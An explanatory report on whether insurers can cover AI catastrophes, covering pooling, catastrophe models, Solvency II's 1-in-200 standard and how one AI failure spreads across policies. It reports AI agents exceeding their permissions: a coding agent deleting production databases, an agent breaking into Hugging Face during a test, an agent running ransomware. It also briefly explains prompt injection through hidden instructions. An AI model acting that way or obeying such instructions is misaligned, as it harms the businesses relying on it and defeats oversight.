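# Insuring AI catastrophes when loss models cannot be tested against data

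## What an insurer needs to know before covering a catastrophe

Insurance against AI catastrophes covers very large losses that artificial intelligence systems might cause, through misuse or malfunction. Some insurers already sell policies that name AI losses. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, lists products that cover a model's errors or copyright claims over generated text, often with tight limits. Catastrophe cover is harder to provide. To decide how much hurricane or earthquake risk to take on, an insurer runs a probability model, which it can compare with a record of past events. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. Whether insurers can cover them anyway depends on what insurers use such a record for, and so on how ordinary insurance works.

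### Pooling and accumulation

An insurer that covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, expects to pay about $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of that total (the usual measure of scatter) is only about $1 million. If each of *n* independent policies has a loss with standard deviation σ, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so the average tends to get closer to what the insurer expected as the pool grows.

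An insurer usually becomes more stable as it takes on more of other people's uncertainties, which Berliner (1984) called the insurance company's paradox in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*. Berliner's conditions were that the insurer charges enough, sees claims often enough, keeps the risks sufficiently independent and watches for accumulation, where one underlying cause produces losses on many policies.

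A catastrophe is accumulation on a large scale. If any two firms' losses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), and selling more policies cannot reduce it below σ√ρ. In the example above, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the total from $1 million to $10 million, as much as the insurer expects to pay in the year. At the extreme, all the losses have a single cause, so either every firm has a loss or none does. The expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

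AI can cause both routine and catastrophic losses. *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024), a consultancy paper, sorts them by the number, size and correlation of the claims. The mildest case is a wrong answer to a single user. For example, Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares to a customer, and a tribunal ordered the airline to reimburse him. An insurer can pool thousands of cases like that. Selby's example at the other extreme is an attack on an AI developer that corrupts the model for every business relying on it, with claims in the millions or hundreds of millions.

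### Premium, limit, capital and reinsurance

*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) breaks a premium into the expected loss, a loading for expenses, and safety loadings for process risk and parameter risk. Process risk is the chance that claims vary around their expected level, while parameter risk is the chance that the insurer has estimated that level incorrectly.

One year's premiums will not pay for a catastrophe, however well the insurer sets them. The rest has to come from capital, the insurer's own money. Investors stand to lose that money and want a return on it, which the insurer also includes in the premium.

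An insurer can set a policy limit without knowing the probability of a loss. If it sells 100 policies, each with an annual limit of $1 million, it cannot owe more than $100 million in claims on them in a year, however wrong its model is. The customer bears any loss above the limit, which can leave the policy hardly worth buying. Biener and colleagues describe cyber insurers that were unsure of the average loss and set such high deductibles and low limits that their policies had little value to corporate risk managers.

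Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* describes how it lets an insurer pass on a concentrated risk. A reinsurer can pool Florida hurricanes with Japanese earthquakes, but this works only if the pooled losses are independent of each other, as the first insurer's were not. According to Selby, cyber insurers passed more than 45% of their premiums to reinsurers in 2021, far more than insurers in other lines. Berliner points out that the world has a limited number of risk carriers and that each further transfer costs money, until the cost exceeds the gain. Pooling across regions also gives little protection against losses from generative AI, which Jia and colleagues expect to spread quickly across policyholders and to hit several lines of insurance together.

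### Inside a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model is a simulation that estimates the probability distribution of insured losses. It starts with an event set, which lists possible events and the annual probability of each. The modeller then adds the exposure, which is what the insurer covers, where it is and what it is worth. Vulnerability is how much damage an event of a given strength does to a given property. Finally, the modeller applies the financial terms (deductibles and limits) to convert damage into the amount the insurer owes.

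In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 coastal buildings worth $1 million each, with a $50,000 deductible and a $600,000 limit per building. The event set contains five storms, and the example assumes that at most one strikes per year to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Buildings hit | Damage per building | Insurer pays | Contribution to average annual loss | Chance of a larger loss in the year |
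|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | $100,000 | $5m | $0.5m | 6.9% |
| B | 4% | 200 | $200,000 | $30m | $1.2m | 2.9% |
| C | 2% | 400 | $300,000 | $100m | $2.0m | 0.9% |
| D | 0.5% | 800 | $450,000 | $320m | $1.6m | 0.4% |
| E | 0.4% | 1,000 | $800,000 | $600m | $2.4m | 0% |

Storm E does $800,000 of damage to each building. The deductible reduces that to $750,000, the limit caps the payment at $600,000 per building, and the insurer owes $600 million in total.

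Multiplying each payment by its probability and adding the results gives an average annual loss of $7.7 million, or $7,700 a building. This is the expected-loss part of the premium. More than half of it comes from storms D and E, which few underwriters will ever see because together they have only a 0.9% chance of happening in any year.

The last column gives the exceedance probability, the chance that the year's loss is greater than a stated amount. Plotting it against the payments gives the exceedance curve. A real model has far more events and a smoother curve, but the curve is read the same way.

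### The 1-in-200-year loss

The 1-in-200-year loss is the annual loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded. With only five storms, the curve falls in steps, and it drops past 0.5% at storm D, so the 1-in-200-year loss here is $320 million. Insurers often use such a percentile as their probable maximum loss, the largest loss they plan for. If this insurer had no other business and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting $320 million at risk, their return would cost $16 million a year, about twice the expected loss. An insurer with other lines of business needs less, because the same capital backs all of them.

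In the European Union, the 0.5% figure is law. Article 101 of Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, sets required capital at the value-at-risk of an insurer's own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, in the rulebook of EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor). This means an insurer should hold enough capital that the chance of a year's losses wiping it out is no more than 1 in 200. According to the law firm Skadden's guide *The Standard Formula* (2024), the aim is for insurers to survive difficult periods and still pay claims. British actuaries were already using the 1-in-200 level before Solvency II took effect, and *What is a 1-in-200?* (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the definitions then in use.

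The requirement applies to the whole company, including its investments, its debtors and its own operations, so a catastrophe model is only one input. The article also refers to "all quantifiable risks", which fits storms well but is less suited to losses that nobody can defensibly quantify. An insurer could therefore, in principle, hold the legally required capital while carrying an AI exposure that is barely reflected in the calculation.

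The standard has critics even where data are plentiful. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, observes that storms, law and medicine have all changed over the past 200 years, which also brought the automobile and digital finance. Since no one has records of 200 comparable years, a 1-in-200-year loss is always the output of a model, for windstorms as much as for software. Heath and colleagues object to considering only reasonably foreseeable events, and want an allowance for events that hit many parts of an insurer, or the whole market, together. A single percentile also doesn't show how large the losses beyond it could be. The coastal insurer with exactly $320 million would be $280 million short after storm E.

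### Berliner's criteria

In a 1982 book, Berliner proposed nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, and researchers still use them. Biener and colleagues applied them to cyber risk, and Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI. Seven of the criteria bear on three questions: can the insurer estimate the loss, can it carry the loss, and will anyone pay the price? The third column below matches these seven to the questions, and randomness of loss bears on both estimating and carrying. The other two criteria, public policy and legal restrictions, concern whether society and the law permit the cover.

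| Criterion | Requirement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses independent and predictable | Estimate, carry |
| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Carry |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Carry |
| Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year | Estimate |
| Information asymmetry | Customers' hidden knowledge and carelessness not excessive | Estimate |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, yet affordable | Pay |
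| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Pay |
| Public policy | Consistent with society's values | Permission |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Permission |

Cyber risk shows how hard it is to estimate large, rare losses. Biener and colleagues searched a database of 22,075 operational losses from 1971 to 2009 and found 994 cyber cases, with a median loss of $1.87 million and a mean of $40.5 million. One case, a $13.3 billion money-laundering affair at the Bank of China, makes up about a third of the total, so leaving it out would lower the mean by about a third. They add that a model is not much use without data to test it against, and that old data mislead when the risk has changed. The problem is worse for AI. Jia and colleagues find little loss history and applications too varied to form a pool of similar risks, though they expect losses to become frequent enough in the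 medium term. More small claims will help an insurer price small claims, but it is much less clear whether they will help it price a catastrophe.

The same two studies disagree about how much loss insurers can bear. Biener and colleagues judged the maximum cyber loss manageable, because past losses were smaller than in other kinds of operational risk and because insurers cap their policies. Two years later, the NotPetya attack caused losses that Selby puts at $10 billion, of which insurance covered $3 billion. The industry survived, consistent with that judgment, but the earlier data listed losses by firm and could not show what one attack might cost across many firms. Jia and colleagues rate maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst obstacles to insuring generative AI. They concede that such ratings are subjective, and theirs rest on arguments about what could go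 wrong, because there are hardly any insurance claims to count.

On price, more than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premium. This is limited evidence of what they would pay for catastrophe cover, because respondents did not have to buy anything and 10% on top of an existing premium may be far below the price of such cover. The keenest respondents also included firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, which is the adverse selection that insurers fear. Buyers have dropped cyber cover before. Selby cites a World Economic Forum finding that the number of organisations with a cyber policy had fallen by 24% since 2022.

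Whether an insurer can estimate a loss and whether it can afford that loss are separate questions. It may estimate a storm loss well and still find it too big to cover, or it may have no idea how likely an AI loss is but be able to cover it because a low policy limit caps what it would pay. Berliner thought that insurers could use spare capacity for new risks "on which no experience exists". Jia and colleagues similarly recommend starting with small trial products and widening cover later, as happened with cyber insurance after its narrow beginnings in the late 1990s. Selby doubts that this approach will extend to the worst class of harm, in which a corrupted model causes correlated claims everywhere, and which may fail Berliner's criteria altogether.

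### Chance variation and model uncertainty

Biener and colleagues' two safety loadings correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Chance variation is the scatter of outcomes when the insurer has the right distribution, and model uncertainty is doubt about which distribution is right. Pooling reduces chance variation relative to premiums, but it does not reduce model uncertainty. In the earlier example of independent firms, if the true chance of loss is 1.5% but the insurer has charged for 1%, the expected shortfall is $5 million on 10,000 policies and $500 million on a million policies. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the standard deviation grows only from about $1.2 million to about $12 million.

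Even a tiny error in a catastrophe's estimated probability can matter. If storm E has an annual chance of 0.6% instead of 0.4%, the average annual loss rises only from $7.7 million to $8.9 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $320 million to $600 million. A century without the storm would be unsurprising at either probability.

The American economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities, from the symmetry of a die or from a long run of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Berliner instead traced uncertainty either to indeterminacy, when nobody could forecast the outcome even in principle, or to ignorance, when the forecaster lacks knowledge that might exist. The cause matters to an insurer because research can reduce only ignorance.

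Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp in practice. Any price an underwriter quotes for an AI catastrophe implies a range of probabilities, whatever she thinks of the evidence, and storm E falls between a die roll, whose odds are known, and an event whose odds are unknown. But AI catastrophes are much closer to uncertainty than storm E is. The dispute over storm E is whether its probability is 0.4% or 0.6%, while informed people may disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of ten or more, and about which events belong in the event set.

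### Misuse and failure

The two kinds of AI catastrophe considered here are misuse and failure. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes by using or tampering with an AI system, as when criminals use AI to automate cyberattacks on a great many companies. Failure is unintended harm caused by the system's own errors or behaviour. Jia and colleagues give the example of a medical system whose faulty diagnoses and treatment plans injure patients on a wide scale.

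AI accidents and misuse differ in intent. This distinction affects the contract because insurers may refuse to cover a policyholder's own deliberate abuse of AI while still covering its accidents. It also affects the loss model because a person who intends harm can respond to defences in a way that a software fault does not. Existing cyber data help little in separating accidents from misuse. Of the 994 cases that Biener and colleagues collected, 903 fell under "actions of people", a category that includes both honest mistakes and sabotage, and only 37 fell under failures of systems and technology. Some events will look like both. If an attacker switches off a model's safeguards at the developer, customers see a system failure, but the event counts as misuse because a person intended the harm.

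## How one AI failure or attack reaches many policies

When an AI failure or attack causes claims on many policies, some of those policies may not mention AI. A law firm whose chatbot invented a citation could claim on its professional liability policy. A manufacturer could claim on its crime policy after thieves used a cloned voice to order a payment. An insurer has to work out which of its policies would pay before adding up what one event might cost.

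### Which policies would pay

In RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson studied how American insurers treat AI losses, using policy forms filed with state regulators, AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws. RAND is a non-profit research institute and does not sell insurance. Romanosky and Robinson found three positions, which Hinton (2026) describes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Some insurers exclude AI losses, and others sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses as covered. The largest group provides silent cover, through policies that neither include nor exclude AI. One insurer can take different positions in different lines of business.

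Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for US insurers, offers optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The main form, CG 40 47, applies to general liability policies, which pay for injury and damage that a business causes to others. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation), according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the insurer still pays for physical harm, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

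The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with its own exclusion, which applies to the use, development and deployment of AI and to what a company says about it. Berkley could refuse a claim if shareholders sued an executive for exaggerating the company's AI abilities or for disclosing too little.

Affirmative cover comes in several narrow forms. Munich Re insures developers and users of AI against underperformance, hallucination (plausible but false output) and bias, among other losses. AXA XL covers firms that build their own AI applications against poisoned training data. Coalition, a cyber insurer, covers AI-related security failures and payments a company makes after being fooled by a deepfake. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell standalone AI policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance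 Exposures*, some affirmative policies apply only to a model the customer has declared in advance. This limits the cover, but the insurer also learns which model each customer depends on.

With silent cover, the outcome of a claim depends on wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind. RAND concludes that when a policy is silent on AI, cover remains possible but disputes are more likely. After a large event, an insurer might not know for years how much it owed, and one court's interpretation of a common clause could decide thousands of similar claims at once.

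RAND could see which forms insurers had filed but not which policies they had sold. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. It identified the silent group by elimination. The filings came from the admitted market, where insurers hold a state licence and submit their forms to the regulator. No insurer had filed a standalone AI policy there when RAND did its research, but several AI products are surplus-lines policies, which insurers sell outside that market (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

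Leung and colleagues mapped the market in more detail by pairing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They used public material to label each of the 1,430 pairs as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a position. Only 461 pairs had a position, and of these 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. They declare no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

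The two studies count different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's finding that silence is the most common position. In the matrix, a start-up's AI policy and the entire market for standard cyber insurance each fill one column. The researchers also labelled a threat as affirmative if an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat their affirmative count as an upper bound. Cover also doesn't closely track reported harm. In a companion paper using 3,054 public incidents, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) had seven affirmative entries and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three entries.

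AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC sells explicit AI cover, and some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and a way to promote new products. RAND's work supports the claim that silent cover is widespread. Policy filings cannot confirm the 90% figure because they do not show how much AI exposure each policy carries.

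Insurers may already be paying AI claims without recording them as AI claims. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) says the insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros over allegedly faulty AI safety systems in vehicles and misleading statements to shareholders about AI. Allianz warns that insurers may file such losses under product liability, directors' liability, cyber or crime. An insurer that reviews each department's claims separately could miss a common cause.

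### The market in late 2026

*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, an opinion article by Phillips (2026), reports that more than 60 US property and casualty groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by November 2026, though not all had put them into use. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Because insurers file state by state, a few dozen groups could produce that many filings. For example, 48 groups that each filed one form in all 49 states would produce 2,352 filings.

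Sources disagree about how many of these exclusions are in force. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's wording or something broader. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited, which fits better with what insurers have said. For example, aicentral reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it was requesting. A filing gives an insurer permission to exclude AI, but the insurer can wait to use it until claims rise.

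Insurers may also add exclusions to different layers of cover at different times. Large companies often buy a primary policy and then further policies that pay only above its limit. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", a trade association for independent insurance agents, quotes speakers who said that insurers were protecting these top layers first and who expected primary insurers to follow. If the speakers are right, a company could have cover for an ordinary AI loss but none for the part of a very large one that exceeds its primary policy's limit.

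Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policy wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading insurers now confirm that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, though a programme with $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude accumulation, meaning any event in which one AI failure affects many customers. Cyber wording can also fail to cover losses that involve no intruder. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at PocketOS used a valid access token to delete the company's production databases in nine seconds.

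AI developers can buy little cover relative to what they might owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* puts the highest limit on Munich Re's policy for model errors at $50 million. It also quotes the chief executive of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, as saying that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Testudo gains from talk of a shortage, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk, but the small limits on offer support both statements.

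### How one event spreads

RAND's study names five mechanisms that could produce accumulation, including universal attacks, common model dependency, AI as a force multiplier, and legal shock.

A universal attack exploits the same vulnerability in many AI systems at once. One likely route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a reported weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking anything. The programmer Simon Willison argues that any AI agent is open to data theft this way if it can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send messages out. That weakness comes from how companies set up their agents, so two companies can share it even if they use different models. Leung and colleagues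 nevertheless rate losses from this set-up as independent. That rating is hard to reconcile with RAND's mechanism, because one attacker could send the same hidden instructions to thousands of companies.

Common model dependency arises when many companies rely on the same foundation model, cloud service or other AI supplier, so that a failure there reaches all of them. Customers notice an outage immediately, and it mainly interrupts their business. A flawed update might give wrong answers for weeks before anyone notices, and lead to claims from the customers' own clients. A supplier can also withdraw a working model. According to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling company CyberCube, Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and Anthropic released it again on July 1.

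To measure this exposure, an insurer needs to know which model each policyholder uses and for what. Laux and colleagues point out that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily show whether the company uses it to draft emails or to approve payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date quickly. Companies that use different models may also share a cloud host or depend on the same chipmaker.

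The published evidence on concentration is vague. Laux and colleagues refer to thousands of organisations relying on a handful of foundation models, Leung and colleagues refer to a small number of providers, and aicentral names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but none of them gives market shares. An insurer would in any case need each provider's share among its own policyholders, weighted by their policy limits.

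Reliance on AI can also worsen a loss that AI did not cause, which Allianz calls an AI-dependency loss. If a company has replaced its claims handlers or dispatchers with AI and kept no fallback, an ordinary power cut or cyberattack will stop its work for longer. An exclusion for losses arising from AI may not apply to such a claim.

AI can make familiar attacks cheaper, faster or more widespread. According to Laux and colleagues, a single criminal operation used AI tools in January and February 2026 to break into more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and found no new software flaw. In July the security firm Sysdig described what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish, with more than 600 separate actions. The agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix.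 Artzt and deVadoss explain that the agent discarded the decryption key, so paying the ransom could not have restored the data. The insured loss would therefore have come from destroyed data and interrupted business.

The Sysdig case had only one victim, but it shows how little human labour an attack may need. The FortiGate case is better evidence that one attacker can use AI to reach many organisations, because it involved hundreds of compromised devices. Cyber insurers already cover both kinds of attack, so AI exclusions on general liability policies would do little to prevent one attacker from causing losses across many policies.

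A legal shock is a ruling or enforcement action that exposes many companies to claims over something they were already doing, even if no system malfunctions. The practice may have been common for years, and insurers will have sold policies throughout that time without charging for the risk. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concerned alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by developers. In one of the largest, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

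The number of insurance policies such a ruling would affect depends on whom the courts hold liable. Few policies are at stake if only developers are liable, because there are few developers, but many more would be if courts extended liability to the many businesses that use the models. The precedents are still unclear. In 2025 a US court rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters to train a competing legal research tool, but the case is under appeal and the judge noted that it did not involve generative AI.

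### CyberCube's event families

RAND classifies AI catastrophes by how losses spread, and CyberCube classifies them by what goes wrong. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six event families. The last column of the table below adds one way each family could reach many policies.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example | Possible route to many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | An AI system's design, training or output breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors | A ruling exposes others who did the same |
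| Output generation failure | AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented citations | Many firms use the same flawed model |
| Automated decision failure | AI itself makes a harmful decision | An OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 | Many firms run agents on the same model |
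| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243m verdict against Tesla after a fatal Autopilot crash | One faulty update reaches a whole fleet |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI, or manipulate it, to cause harm | Deepfake colleagues persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25.6m | A self-spreading attack moves between firms |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI model or its infrastructure fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Fable 5 | All users lose the model together |

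Laux and colleagues suggest that an insurer use the classification to check its policies, marking whether its cyber, crime, property, liability and other policies cover each of the six families, exclude it or leave it unclear. They expect no single policy type to contain all six. An insurer could therefore cap its AI losses in its cyber department and still owe far more than it planned, because the same failure also produced liability claims.

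CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits if they decide that AI needs new ones. Its classification gives no probabilities or loss amounts, so it could help an insurer write the event set for a catastrophe model but not set the annual chance of each event. Most of its examples also involve a loss to only one company. Laux and colleagues identify supply chain and dependency failure as one of the most systemic categories, because it can affect every user of a model at the same time.

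### What a common failure does to the 1-in-200-year loss

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit. Every policy has a 1% chance of a claim in the year, and each claim uses the full limit. The expected loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer has a 0.7% chance of more than 18 claims and a 0.3% chance of more than 19, so its 1-in-200-year loss is $19 million.

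Now suppose that 0.6 percentage points of that 1% come from a single failure that hits every policy. Each customer is as likely to claim as before, and the expected loss is still $10 million, with $6 million from the common failure (0.6% of $1 billion) and $4 million from independent claims. But the insurer now has a 0.6% chance of losing $1 billion, which is above the 0.5% threshold, so its 1-in-200-year loss is $1 billion.

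In every year without the common failure, the insurer would see about four claims when it had charged for ten. It might wrongly conclude from its own records that its prices were too high and cut them.

The table compares these two cases with two others that have the same expected loss. The premium before expenses is the expected loss plus a 5% return on capital equal to the 1-in-200-year loss. This assumes the insurer has no other business.

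| Source of each policy's 1% chance | Expected loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $10m | $19m | $10,950 |
| 0.4 points from one common failure | $10m | $15m | $10,750 |
| 0.6 points from one common failure | $10m | $1,000m | $60,000 |
| 0.6 points from the failure of one of four models, each used by a quarter of customers | $10m | $254m | $22,700 |

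The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the 1-in-200-year loss. A common failure has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, just below the measure's 0.5% threshold, so the measure leaves out the $1 billion loss and falls to $15 million, less than if there were no common failure. An insurer that held only that much capital would look safer than a competitor whose losses are independent, but it would have a 1-in-250 chance of ruin every year.

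The last row shows what the insurer gains by spreading its customers across four models. At least one model fails in 2.4% of years, about four times as often as with a single model, but each failure costs around a quarter as much. The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. A universal attack, or an outage at a cloud host that all four use, would cause the $1 billion loss again.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims arriving together because of an AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The total loss would depend as much on the limits of the affected policies as on how many policies the mistake reaches, since 10,000 claims averaging $40,000 would also come to $400 million.

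### Does a foundation-model failure meet the criteria?

Leung and colleagues considered a failure at one provider that affects every customer using its model. They tested this case against six insurability criteria, which they condensed from Berliner's.

| Criterion | Result | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is random | Met | Customers neither choose nor can predict when a model fails |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Partly met | Providers publish incident reports, but few failures have happened |
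| Losses are independent | Fails | Every customer of the failed model has a loss together |
| Maximum loss is bounded | Fails | The number of customers is large and growing |
| Price suits buyer and insurer | Fails | A premium that covered the worst case would cost more than buyers would pay |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | Met | Customers do not control the provider |

The failure of independence is the firmest of these results, because it follows from many customers using the same model. Leung and colleagues regard this lack of independence and price as the binding constraints. They rate hallucination as fully insurable, including on independence, although one of their examples of a foundation-model failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate more. Their rating fits a model that makes occasional, unrelated errors for different customers. If an update causes the same error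 everywhere, the losses are no longer independent, and the insurer pays for them under its hallucination cover. An insurer therefore cannot keep accumulation out of its portfolio just by covering only perils listed as insurable.

The argument about maximum loss applies to the economy more than to an insurer. In the worked example, policy limits capped the insurer's loss at $1 billion, no matter how many other companies used the failed model. But an insurer can rely on that cap only if it knows which policies would pay. Silent cover weakens this protection because the same customer might claim under its cyber, professional liability and directors' policies after one failure.

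In the worked example, the common failure raised the premium for $1 million of cover from about $11,000 to $60,000, which supports Leung and colleagues' argument about price but does not prove it. Many buyers would refuse that premium, though a company that a long outage could bankrupt might accept it. An insurer with other business could also charge less. Leung and colleagues give no figures for the premium or for what buyers would pay, so their finding that the premium would be too high is a judgement.

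Martin Eling, a co-author of the Geneva Association study, makes a similar distinction among AI losses. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure.

Leung and colleagues may be too generous in rating probability as partly assessable. Providers' incident reports mostly record short outages and faults, which are weak evidence of how often a model will fail badly enough to produce claims from most of its users. Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* is stricter. It argues that the largest failures have not yet happened at scale, so there is no frequency to observe and any modelled price for them rests on an assumption. As a reinsurer, Gen Re would have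 to pay for such failures, which gives it a reason to be cautious. But in the worked example, raising the chance of a common failure from 0.4% to 0.6% moved the 1-in-200-year loss from $15 million to $1 billion, and an insurer could not determine from a few years of outage reports which chance was right.

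## What can be validated when there is no loss record

Insurers can test a catastrophe model in four ways, and only one needs a record of catastrophes. In a code test, they check that the software calculates what its documentation describes. In a component test, they compare each part of the model with evidence about that part, such as the damage a given wind speed does to a roof. In an outcome test, they compare the whole model's predicted losses with actual losses. In a decision test, they ask whether the model is accurate enough for a particular use, such as setting a policy limit or deciding how much capital to hold.

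The coastal insurer's five-storm model shows how code, component and outcome tests differ. For storm E, the model subtracts the $50,000 deductible before it applies the $600,000 limit. If a programmer reversed those steps, the model would give $550,000 a building instead of $600,000, and the storm's total would be $50 million too low. A code test would find that mistake without any storm data. For a component test, engineers could check the storm's $800,000 of damage per building by studying how buildings break in strong winds. An outcome test of the storm's 0.4% annual chance would take many centuries.

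A model of AI losses can pass a code test as easily as a hurricane model can. *How to Gain Confidence in the Results of Internal Risk Models?*, a guide to validation techniques, recommends writing each piece of code only once where possible, to keep the model's parts consistent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on companies that sell AI subscriptions with usage caps, describes the mathematics of correlated losses as mature. One tool is the copula, a formula that joins separate loss distributions and sets how often their extremes coincide. No AI catastrophe has produced the losses needed to estimate how often that happens, so the paper proposes using data from cloud outages, incidents at software suppliers and updates that made an AI model worse. A code test can't show whether an estimate from these other events, which is the model's most important input, holds for AI catastrophes.

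### How hurricane models pass without the worst storm

Modellers can gather evidence about a storm like E even if nobody has ever seen one. They split the loss into parts, such as how often hurricanes reach the coast, how hard the wind blows at each building and how much damage that wind does. Ordinary storms supply evidence about every part. Engineers learn more about roofs from each one that is damaged, and physics ties a hurricane's wind speed to air pressure and sea temperature. Aon's Florida model combines the official record of Atlantic hurricanes with sea-surface temperatures, regional vulnerability factors and recent claims data, according to Aon's own account, relayed in Coverager's *Aon’s Florida hurricane model certified for ratemaking*.

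Earthquake modellers use similar evidence. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so seismologists can estimate the rate of large ones from the frequent small ones. They can also dig trenches across a fault to date ruptures from before written records.

Estimates for the extreme tail are still extrapolations. A damage curve fitted to moderate winds may be wrong for stronger ones. After a huge storm, builders and materials run short, which raises the cost of every repair, and this effect does not show up in data from small storms.

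Florida reviews hurricane models before insurers use them to set residential rates. A modelling company submits documentation to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025), which lists any gaps in it and any doubts about the model's operation or theory. A professional team visits the company to examine the doubts, and the company can explain its trade secrets in a closed meeting. The commission then votes. In June 2025 it approved a version of Moody's hurricane models for residential rate filings (Mixides, 2025, *Moody’s releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*). Approval is therefore also a decision test, but only for residential rate filings. A reinsurer that pays only for the very largest storms depends more on the tail of the loss distribution and would need more evidence.

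Modellers can test some parts of an AI catastrophe model in the same way. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, checks its assumed loss amounts against cyber losses. It does not use cyber losses to estimate how often agents will cause losses, because no systematic claims history exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents with a standard classification. Such a database would help with component tests, since insurers could compare what similar failures cost different customers.

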